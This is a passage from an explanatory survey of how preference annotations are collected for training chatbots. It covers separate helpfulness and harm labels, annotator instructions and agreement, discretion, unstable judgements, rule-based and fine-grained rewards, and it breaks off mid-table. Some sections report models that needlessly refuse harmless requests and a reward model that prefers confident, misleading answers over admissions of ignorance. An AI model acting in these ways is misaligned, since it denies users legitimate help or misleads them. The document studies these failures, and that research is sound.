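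GPT-4's involvement also makes the annotators' consistency hard to interpret. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 agreed 82.3% of the time, but GPT-4 had already recommended labels to the workers. To find out how independent the two qualities are, a developer could have one group of people judge only helpfulness and another judge only harmlessness, without showing either group any earlier labels.

### What the separation achieves

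Ji and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of single and separate judgements. They trained three versions of Alpaca, a small open model, with each kind of data. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original:

| Model | Helpfulness, single | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
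| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgements gave better results in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Both qualities improved, which is encouraging because a model could easily gain on one by sacrificing the other. However, the researchers used ordinary RLHF with the single judgements and Safe RLHF with the separate ones. Safe RLHF also had the safe/unsafe labels and the adjustable penalty for harm, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking two questions. A fairer test would also include ordinary RLHF using two reward models trained on the separate rankings, with their scores added using a fixed weight.

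Meta argues that using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness makes each model's task easier, since a single model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as well as pick the better response. The results in *Llama 2* fit this explanation, but they don't include a single reward model trained equally on both kinds of data. Anthropic's largest reward models performed well when trained on a mixture of the two, which suggests that the advantage of separate models shrinks as models grow.

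The evidence that separation reduces needless refusals is weaker still. Anthropic's overcautious models came from a project that had collected the two kinds of judgement separately from the beginning. Changing the balance between the two helped, though this is easier when the data are separate. With a single overall judgement, a developer who wanted fewer refusals would first have to find the relevant comparisons or collect new ones.

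PKU-SafeRLHF is also poorly suited to measuring needless refusals. AI models wrote 77.6% of its prompts under instructions to ask for something harmful, and refusing such a request is usually right. To measure needless refusals, a developer has to ask the model harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count how often it refuses. A higher overall win rate for helpfulness doesn't show whether the model refuses fewer of these questions or gives better answers when it does answer.

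### What two labels still leave out

Separate labels record which criterion the annotator applied, which removes one source of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. But they don't record why the annotator thought a response met that criterion. The two annotators who preferred A to B for different reasons would both call A "more helpful", so that label is as ambiguous as "better" was.

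The same is true of harm. Ji and colleagues' categories narrow down the reason, and their severity levels show roughly how serious the harm is. An annotator could label response B "Endangering Public Health" at the minor level, for which the guidelines give the example of cooking with stale ingredients. The annotators labeled the advice on bribery as privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime. These labels are much more informative than "unsafe", but they don't identify the sentence that caused the problem, and their accuracy depends on what the annotator knows.

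Treating honesty as part of helpfulness can produce a reward model that favors misleading answers. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose the better response in 86% of them. In the three cases where it was most confidently wrong, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. In one of these, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The reward model scored a detailed explanation with subtle mistakes far above a response that said it didn't know and suggested a search. Part of the reason may be that people wrote these responses, while the reward model was trained on model-generated text. But the result is also consistent with annotators rewarding answers that looked helpful without checking whether they were true.

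### Who sets the trade-off

When annotators give a single overall judgement, each of them decides how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness, and the reward model learns a blend of their decisions. With separate judgements, the developer makes this decision instead, and may express it as a weight, a limit on harm, each dataset's share of the training data, or a list of prompts tagged as risky. The developer can then apply one policy consistently and change it without asking annotators to start again. However, the judgements provide no evidence for preferring one weight to another, such as 0.7 to 0.5.

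In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators compared the same pairs of responses on helpfulness, on harmlessness, and overall. A developer could look at the pairs in which one response was more helpful and the other less harmful, and check which one annotators preferred overall. This could provide some evidence of how the project's 28 annotators balanced the two qualities, at least for the mostly harmful requests in the dataset.

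Raters' judgments do not show how helpfulness and harmlessness should be balanced for everyone else. A chemist and the parent of a small child may want different answers about cleaning products, and a dangerous answer may harm people who never use the chatbot. Askell and colleagues expect ideas of what is harmful to vary between people, cultures and situations, and they make whoever deploys the system responsible for the definition.

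## What annotators do when the criteria are vague

A developer who asks annotators which of two responses is more helpful must decide how much to tell them about what "helpful" means. In 2022, Anthropic told its annotators very little, while OpenAI gave them definitions, examples and a rule for conflicts.

### Two sets of instructions from 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to test their training methods rather than define good behaviour, so they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes their explanation that they hoped diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. This can work if annotators broadly share an idea of helpfulness, because their individual differences then partly cancel out over thousands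 of comparisons, but it doesn't work if most of them misunderstand the task in the same way.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI defined a helpful response as one that helps the user solve their task, an honest response as one that doesn't make up information or mislead, and a harmless response as one that doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm. Their instructions also gave examples of helpfulness, such as answering the question the user meant to ask, not rambling, and not assuming that "football" means American football.

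For the final evaluation, OpenAI added a rule that truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness when they conflicted. But annotators should prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

These instructions would settle most of the ranking in the chicken example. Response B (friendly, detailed and wrong) is far less truthful than response C (a refusal), so C ranks higher. Responses A and D are both correct, but D is long-winded, so A ranks higher, based on the instructions' example about rambling. Annotators still have to decide for themselves what counts as "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful".

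OpenAI also changed its order of priorities between labelling training data and evaluating the finished models. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the data that the reward model learned from. The researchers explain that doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work.

Better wording could not fix every criterion. OpenAI's label "potentially harmful" required annotators to speculate about how customers would use the text, as noted earlier, and a definition of harm would not have changed that. The narrower questions that replaced the label, such as whether a response contains violent content, are mostly about things an annotator can see in the text.

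### Why 63% and 72.6% are not comparable

Anthropic's annotators agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These figures measure different things, so the gap of almost ten percentage points doesn't show that OpenAI's more detailed instructions raised agreement. Annotators can agree with each other on a reading of "helpful" that the researchers don't share, and comparing annotators only with each other would not reveal this.

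The two companies' annotators also judged different material. Anthropic's annotators compared pairs of responses in conversations they steered themselves, while OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses to prompts written mostly by customers. A ranking of nine includes easy pairs, such as the best and the worst, which raise agreement. OpenAI also let annotators declare ties, so its agreement rate depends partly on how the researchers counted ties.

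OpenAI had also selected its annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, as Buyl and colleagues point out. Such people might agree with each other more often even without instructions. However, a second group of OpenAI annotators, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the screening probably doesn't explain much of the agreement.

Neither rate is very high, since two people who choose at random between two responses agree half the time. If we ignore ties, 63% becomes 0.26 and 72.6% becomes 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To measure the effect of the instructions, a developer would have to randomly split similar annotators into two groups, give each group a different set of instructions and have both judge the same responses.

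Anthropic's training worked despite low agreement. Annotators preferred the trained model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. But both the training and this evaluation relied on crowdworkers' preferences, so the result shows that the model learned to write what crowdworkers prefer, whatever they took "helpful" to mean.

### How annotators fill the gaps

When instructions leave something out, annotators have to supply it themselves. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI give an example in a 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, a method that scores responses against written rules. Annotators were ranking responses to users who had brought up self-harm, and some favoured responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. A model trained on these rankings could learn to give that number to everyone, and correcting such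 a problem often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

Measuring agreement might not have exposed the mistake, because annotators who all had an American user in mind could have agreed perfectly. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make the general argument in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Agreement is evidence that a measurement is repeatable, but a repeatable measurement can still be wrong, since annotators may misread vague instructions in the same way.

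Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad annotations: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. The hotline case seems to combine ambiguity about where the user lives with the annotators' own background. "Potentially harmful" looks more like impossibility. The remedies differ by source. A sentence about users' locations might have fixed the hotline problem, but more annotators from the same country would not have.

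Expert annotators also fill gaps in the criteria. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), researchers who collect preferences often leave the criteria underspecified, especially when the annotators are experts, because they don't consider it their place to tell experts what matters. The reward model is supposed to learn what matters from the experts' choices.

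Hou and colleagues examined how citations affected such choices in two collections of answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 from a pool of 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise. They used a regression to estimate how a response's chance of winning changed when it exceeded its rival by one standard deviation on a feature, with the other features held constant.

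| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between citations and reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |
| Longer response | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

In both collections, experts favoured responses that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations. They may have disliked clutter, or the extra citations may have supported the text poorly. The experts could look up the sources, but the labels don't show whether they did. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to favour responses that leave out citations a careful reader would want.

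The results are only correlations, and the researchers didn't compare vague instructions with detailed ones, so the results can't show that vagueness caused these preferences. The contrast in the last row does show that two groups of experts, both judging scientific answers, can produce data that favour quite different responses, though the collections also used different models and questions, which may explain part of the contrast.

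### When principles agree, conflict or are silent

Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to decide which response is better "alignment discretion". They compare annotators to judges, who also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. But an annotator records only a label, while a judge usually has to give reasons for a decision, which a higher court can review.

How much discretion annotators have depends on what the principles imply for a particular pair of responses. Suppose a developer has three principles for the chicken question:

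| Pair | Be accurate | Avoid harm | Answer the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | No preference | Agreement on A |
| B and C | C | C | B | Conflict |
| A and D | No preference | No preference | No preference | Silence |

The principles settle an annotator's choice only when they agree. The annotator has to decide which principle takes priority when they conflict, and can choose for any reason when none of them applies. In that last case, nobody can use the principles to explain the choice. Adding a principle about brevity would settle the choice between A and D, but it could create conflicts elsewhere, for example when a longer answer is more accurate.

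Buyl and colleagues looked for these three cases in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and in PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public how a chatbot should behave. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which response in a pair fitted it better, or whether neither did.

The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In one such pair, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is right. One response asks the user to consider how belief in God might be good for the friend, which fits "balance both sides" and "avoid harm". The other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend, which fits "be helpful" and "be obedient". The annotator preferred the first response.

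### How annotators use their discretion

The first measure, which Buyl and colleagues call discretion arbitrariness, applies when the principles agree:

arbitrariness = choices against the agreed response / all choices where the principles agree

The second measure, supremacy, applies when two principles conflict. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different responses in 100 pairs, and annotators side with "avoid harm" in 70 of them, its supremacy over "be helpful" is 0.7. The researchers then convert these results into a priority score for each principle, using the same formula that Bradley–Terry uses to score responses. A supremacy of 0.7 corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85.

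Finally, they compare two annotators' priorities by counting how many pairs of principles the two put in opposite orders. A discrepancy of 0% means that the orders are identical, and 100% means that one is the reverse of the other. The table shows some of the results, with discrepancies measured against the human annotators:

| Who judged | Arbitrariness, Anthropic | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, Anthropic | Discrepancy, PKU |
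|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

In Anthropic's data, when principles conflicted, people most often favored the ones opposing conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" were among the principles they favored least often. No principle won or lost every conflict.

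"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the 28.9%. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had asked them only which response was more harmful. The paper also counts the principles as agreeing when just one favours a response and the other 20 favour neither. If that one principle were "be helpful", an annotator who correctly judged the response it favoured to be more harmful would count as arbitrary.

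The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. The researchers acknowledge that its own arbitrariness is below 1% because they tested it against its own judgements. The human figure for PKU-SafeRLHF may be lower for a similar reason, since GPT-4 had recommended labels to those annotators and GPT-4o, a related model, is likely to share some of its views.

Carelessness probably explains only part of the 28.9%. Random slips should mostly cancel out when a model learns from tens of thousands of choices, yet the reward model still went against the agreed response in 21.8% of cases. Some of that will be the model's own error, but the rest suggests that annotators applied a fairly consistent standard that differed from how GPT-4o interpreted the principles.

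Buyl and colleagues also conclude that RLHF may fail to pass annotators' priorities on to the language model, because Llama 3 8B ranked the principles very differently from the annotators after RLHF. But its scores were almost the same before RLHF, and going against the agreed response two thirds of the time is worse than guessing. A small model may simply be bad at comparing two texts on request. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) raises the broader problem that such tests use a fixed set of responses, so they can't show how often a model would ask a clarifying question, refuse or give a cautious answer when writing its own response.

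### Answers without opinions

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the assumption we have made so far that annotators have preferences and differ only in how they apply the criteria. They draw on about sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to sort annotators' answers into four types.

Some answers don't reflect an opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no view but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that offering "I don't know" as an option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

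In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. The preference reversals described earlier are another example. Such answers contain some information about what a person cares about, but different wording could have changed them.

The third type of answer reflects a fault in the measurement. An annotator may not have read the response, or annotators may understand a word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on.

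The fourth type is a genuine preference. It should stay fairly stable over time and under different wordings, fit the person's related attitudes and predict what they choose. Ghafouri and colleagues expect genuine preferences when one response is clearly better than the other, and more trouble with political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value. They don't claim that genuine preferences are rare.

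### Testing whether judgements are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the four types in the PRISM dataset described earlier, whose annotators scored responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which the same annotator had scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart, and they sorted these by hand:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
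| Formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Faulty measurement | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The sorting depended on the researchers' own view of what people could plausibly care about. They assigned all 18 greetings and similar exchanges to the first type because they couldn't think of a preference that might apply to them. An annotator might have scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 100 one time because it was fine and at 50 another because it was ordinary. The responses were identical, but the surrounding conversations and the rival responses on the screen may have differed.

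The 25 cases also can't be used to estimate how common missing opinions are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear too, because the main text reports that 19.9% of very similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart, while an appendix gives 54.9% for the same similarity threshold.

The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers picked seven pairs of similar prompts and considered the two prompts equivalent in three of them. When an annotator rated both prompts in one of these three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing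 automatic shutdowns.

No sensible standard of harm explains a 100-point gap between those two requests, but a smaller gap might be reasonable. Annotators rated the first request 79.6 on average and the second 64.7. So as a group they seem to have seen a difference that the researchers didn't, perhaps because ignoring alarms sounded more reckless.

In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher rating because it was more graphic, concerned younger children, asked for more personal details or lacked a stated safety purpose. Annotators rated the other prompt higher by about 15 points or more 7.9% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. This looks like a slip or a misunderstanding of the scale, either of which is hard to distinguish from having no opinion.

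A survey asked 15 people to rate further prompts in two wordings. Two of them gave scores at least 15 points apart. The survey was too small to estimate how common the problem is.

### Did filtering change who was counted?

According to the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Both claims depend on how the researchers measured inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator:

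inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / average variance of random groups of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 0 means someone rates everything in a theme similarly, while a ratio of 1 means their ratings vary as much within the theme as in a random selection of prompts. The researchers treat low ratios as evidence of stable preferences.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for safety advice to a request for a dangerous method. One annotator rates them 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random groups of either person's ratings have an average variance of 800, the first annotator's ratio is 0.025 and the second's is 1. The filter would be more likely to remove the second annotator, who may have read the prompts more carefully. The measure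 also doesn't test whether an annotator would give the same prompt the same rating twice.

Filtering favours strict annotators. Annotators with below-median ratios rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios, and the correlation between the ratio and an annotator's average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. It could also mean that annotators who see danger in almost every prompt on a sensitive theme get low ratios because they make fewer distinctions.

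The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves of the group, not the effect of filtering. If the halves are equal in size, removing the more permissive half raises the overall average by half the gap, about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure also seems to need correcting. The simulation behind it repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority's verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with the verdicts from all annotators, 17 prompts flipped when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how it gets 18.6% from these counts. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, and 17 plus 11 is 18.7% of 150, so the published figure may be the sum of the two counts, even though they come from opposite filters. In that case, removing only the less consistent half would flip 17 prompts, or about 11%.

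Removing annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, because a panel of five is small and many prompts divide opinion. A useful control would remove a random half of the annotators and count the flips. Another would remove the most permissive half, to see whether the consistency filter has a different effect.

Filtering probably did little to change the demographic mix of the annotators who were counted. Age, sex, race, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, although a sample of 97 annotators is too small to rule out small effects. Filtering clearly did change the mix of opinions, because it gave more weight to people with a strict view of harm. A developer who used it would therefore be choosing a policy on harm as well as cleaning the data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

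A more direct check is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. The repeated items would identify people who answer almost at random without penalizing anyone for being strict or lenient. An "unsure" option would also help, so that annotators without an opinion don't have to invent one.

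### Disagreement over values and over meanings

Annotators can have genuine preferences and answer repeated items consistently while understanding a word differently, so repeating items doesn't reveal the difference. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose D over A every time, and someone who always takes it to mean easy to act on will choose A.

If the developer asked these two annotators which response they would rather receive, both might pick A. Their dispute would then be about the meaning of "helpful", and the developer should change the question. But if one wants background information and the other doesn't, they disagree about what makes a good response. No definition can show that either is mistaken, so instead of changing the question, the developer might train models that adapt to each user.

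A developer who confuses the two kinds of disagreement might build a personalised model for people who only read a word differently, or might keep clarifying the instructions until a real difference disappears from the data. Some disagreements are of neither kind. For example, annotators may have different beliefs about how long chicken keeps.

To find differences in meaning, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria. They also recommend differential item functioning, a statistical method for finding questions that people from different groups answer differently even though they hold similar views overall.

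It seems simpler to define the word and see whether the disagreement goes away. If it persists, it was probably not about the word's meaning. If it goes away, the annotators may now understand the question in the same way, or they may be following a definition they don't agree with. To tell these apart, a developer could ask annotators which response in each pair fits the definition better and which they would rather receive.

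### The case for leaving criteria open

The more precisely instructions specify what annotators should prefer, the more the data reflect the developer's preferences instead of the annotators'. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns models with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than with "human values" in any broader sense. Detailed instructions are reasonable for a company deciding how its product should behave, but they are a poor way to find out what other people want.

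Rules can also hide disagreement among annotators. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer A to D because it is shorter, and four prefer D because it explains more. If the instructions say to choose the shorter of two correct answers, all ten choose A. Agreement rises to 100%, but four in ten people like these annotators would still prefer D. A developer who looks only at the agreement rate will think the instructions have improved the data.

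More rules can't remove the need for judgement. Razeghi argues that a general principle doesn't determine which facts of a case matter or how much weight the principle should have against others, and that adding more principles doesn't solve this. Under OpenAI's rule for conflicts, for example, annotators still have to judge what counts as "slightly" less truthful. Buyl and colleagues agree that some discretion is unavoidable and even necessary, but they object to discretion that nobody records or reviews.

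That objection is the main weakness of the case for open criteria. If the developer doesn't define "helpful", the annotators do, and they are also a small, unelected group (about 40 people at OpenAI). Open criteria reveal disagreement only if several people judge the same responses and the developer records each person's choice. If each pair gets only one judgement, or the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the data won't show that four people preferred D, just as it wouldn't under a strict rule.

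A developer can also give annotators instructions on some questions and ask for their preferences on others. Annotators who favoured the US hotline were not saying that people elsewhere deserve no help, so an instruction to assume that users may live in any country would have corrected the mistake without overriding anyone's values. But people do differ on how much explanation should accompany a correct answer about chicken, and a developer learns more by asking them what they prefer than by telling them what to prefer.

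## Rules, checklists and written reasons

Besides asking which response an annotator prefers, a developer can ask why, whether a response breaks a particular rule, where it goes wrong, or which items on a checklist it satisfies.

| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge records | How training uses the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named rules | A conversation and one rule | Whether the chatbot broke the rule | A reward model learns to predict violations, and its score counts alongside a preference score |
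| Marked errors | One response and its sources | The faulty parts and the type of each error | Separate reward models score each part of a response |
| Written reasons | Two responses | A choice and a sentence or two explaining it | The choice trains a reward model, and the reasons can train an AI judge that explains its verdicts |
| Rubric | One response and a list of requirements | Yes or no for each item | The weighted share of items met becomes the reward |

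The judge may be a person or an AI model, which is often called a grader. Developers who use rubrics as rewards rely on AI graders because people can't read every response in training.

### Breaches of named rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its research chatbot Sparrow to follow 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. An annotator saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it in conversation, and recorded whether it had. In a separate task, annotators picked the best of several responses.

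The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgements. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule, so one model can cover all 23 rules. Reinforcement learning rewarded Sparrow for both its preference score and its average score on the rules.

When answering a user, Sparrow could also draft eight responses and show the one with the highest combined score:

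combined score = preference factor × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the response follows a given rule. The preference factor lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when the preference score is average. Suppose a response has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules but only a 1% chance of following the last one. The rule part of its score is 0.81, compared with 0.99 for a response with a 99% chance of following each of the 23 rules. A preference score one point above average raises the preference factor from 0.5 to 0.73, which more than offsets the almost certain violation.

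Annotators who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, less often than with the comparison models, and annotators also preferred Sparrow's answers. But training did not help with the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was because they had collected less data on these rules, in order to protect annotators' well-being, because convincing sources for bad answers were available on the web, and because many of the people who chose between responses had never worked with the rules.

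Sparrow's developers also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. Annotators held 1,078 conversations with Sparrow's starting model, trying in about half of them to make it break a specific rule and in the rest to make it break a general rule against harmful statements. Two people then judged each conversation against each rule. They agreed more about whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific harm rules (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than about whether it had broken the general one (0.37). Because both figures describe the same conversations, they are better evidence that specific criteria raise agreement than the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreement rates.

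A reward model that read the specific rules was better at detecting violations than one trained only to label conversations safe or unsafe. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, it would rank them correctly 85% of the time, against 77% for the general model. The two models also differed in how they produced their answers, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

Specific rules take more work. To avoid tiring annotators, the researchers had each person judge at most five rules per conversation. Under that limit, getting two judgments on each of 20 rules takes eight people per conversation.

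Rules also miss whatever their writers didn't think of. In at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule, annotators found harms that no specific rule covered, so Glaese and colleagues see the general rule as a way to discover new specific ones. But it wouldn't reveal harms that appear only across many responses. A chatbot can obey the rule against stereotypes in every answer and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer reinforces a stereotype.

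### Errors marked in the text

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the faulty parts of a response. The model had answered factual questions using passages that the annotators could also read. Annotators looked for three types of error, and the researchers trained a reward model for each:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, scored for each part of a sentence
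- incorrect or unverifiable facts, scored for each sentence
- missing information, scored once for the whole response

The relevance and factual models give +1 to a part without an error and −1 to a part with one. Training multiplies these scores by a weight of 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for each of the other two. If B had four sentences and only the one recommending ten days was wrong, its factual rewards would be +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. These give the model much more precise information than a single score for B would. But they add up to 1.0, while A's single correct sentence gets only 0.5, so marking the error isn't enough to give A the higher total.

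Wu and colleagues report that collecting this feedback takes no longer than collecting preferences, at about six minutes per question for each. But in that time an annotator either marked and corrected one response or compared four responses in pairs, so marking errors took about four times as long per response.

The results slightly favour marked errors. On 200 test questions, annotators rated the new model's answer better overall than that of a model trained on preferences in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and equal in 45%. That is 61 wins to 49, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that its answers are more complete is stronger, with 39 wins to 19. The new model also made fewer errors of the other two types. Training on preferences had reduced factual errors too, but it had made the text less relevant or more repetitive.

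Improving an answer's score on one of the three reward models can lower its score on another, so someone still has to choose the weights. When the researchers lowered the weight for relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. As measured by the reward models, the share of factually correct sentences rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of relevant text fell from 64% to 43%. Without the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the passages.

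### Reasons beside a choice

Annotators can also explain their choices in their own words. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's largest collection of this kind, contains comparisons of 40,476 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators judged each pair, using the same answer options as in HelpSteer2-Preference, and each justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Those who judged science and programming questions needed a relevant degree or work experience.

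Such reasons could distinguish the two annotators who both preferred A, if one wrote that ten days is unsafe and the other that A gets to the point. Ordinary reward model training doesn't use such text, but a developer can use it to train an AI judge that writes a critique before giving its verdict. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes an attempt to improve such judges with human critiques. As part of the method, an AI model reads the two responses and lists one to five decisive points that a good critique should address. The model isn't shown the human critiques or the annotators' choices, so it can't repeat them.

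It is harder to tell whether the written reasons are true. In their earlier collection, HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons by topic. About 90% mentioned qualities close to those in the annotation instructions, such as accuracy and clarity. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned anything related to sycophancy. Earlier research had found that style and sycophancy strongly influence people's judgements, and Wang and colleagues conclude that their instructions had directed annotators to substance.

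The same figures would appear if style had influenced annotators without their noticing or admitting it. Someone won over by B's friendly tone might write that B is "more thorough", which sounds like a better reason and is also true. The instructions could have changed what annotators wrote without changing what they chose. A developer could test this by rewriting a response to sound more confident without changing its content. If annotators then switched to it but still wrote about accuracy, their reasons would be rationalisations.

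### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Sparrow's developers collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations. Two years later, OpenAI replaced most of this kind of work with an AI grader. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted detailed control over how a model refuses dangerous requests, and a way to fix mistakes such as the US hotline without collecting new judgements. They contrast their rules with the broad principles in earlier AI feedback methods, such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which leave the AI to decide what is harmful.

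Their method breaks each policy into propositions, which are yes/no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". It works as follows:

1. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
2. Written rules say which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. For a request that the model should refuse, a short, polite refusal is ideal and a judgemental one is less good.
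3. An AI model writes about four responses of different quality to each of some 6,700 prompts, and the researchers fit a weight for each proposition so that the total scores put these responses in the right order.
4. During reinforcement learning, the weighted sum is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁ × φ₁ + *w*₂ × φ₂ + …

Here φ is the grader's probability for a proposition and *w* is its weight. (The actual method also gives weights to the combinations in step 2.) Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, the grader is certain about every proposition, and the weights are +1 for refusing, −1 for judgemental language and −3 for disallowed content:

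| Response | Helpfulness score | Weighted sum | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the instructions | 2.0 | −3 | −1.0 |
| Refuses politely | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| Refuses and lectures the user | 0.4 | +1 − 1 = 0 | 0.4 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the dangerous answer first. The loss used to fit the weights is zero only if each response scores at least one point higher than every response that should rank below it, as in this example.

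The method depends heavily on the grader. On responses that the researchers labelled, average accuracy was 44% for the smallest grader, 68% and 75% for the next two, and 94% for the largest, a model about the size of GPT-4. The researchers labelled only 518 responses and used them to tune the grader's prompts, so accuracy on new responses may be lower.

Mu and colleagues compared the method with human feedback and with training on helpfulness alone. Researchers who didn't know which model had written a response judged whether it was safe and whether it needlessly refused a harmless request. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which is close to their average but falls further when one is low.

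| Training | Safe responses | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score | Combined score, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
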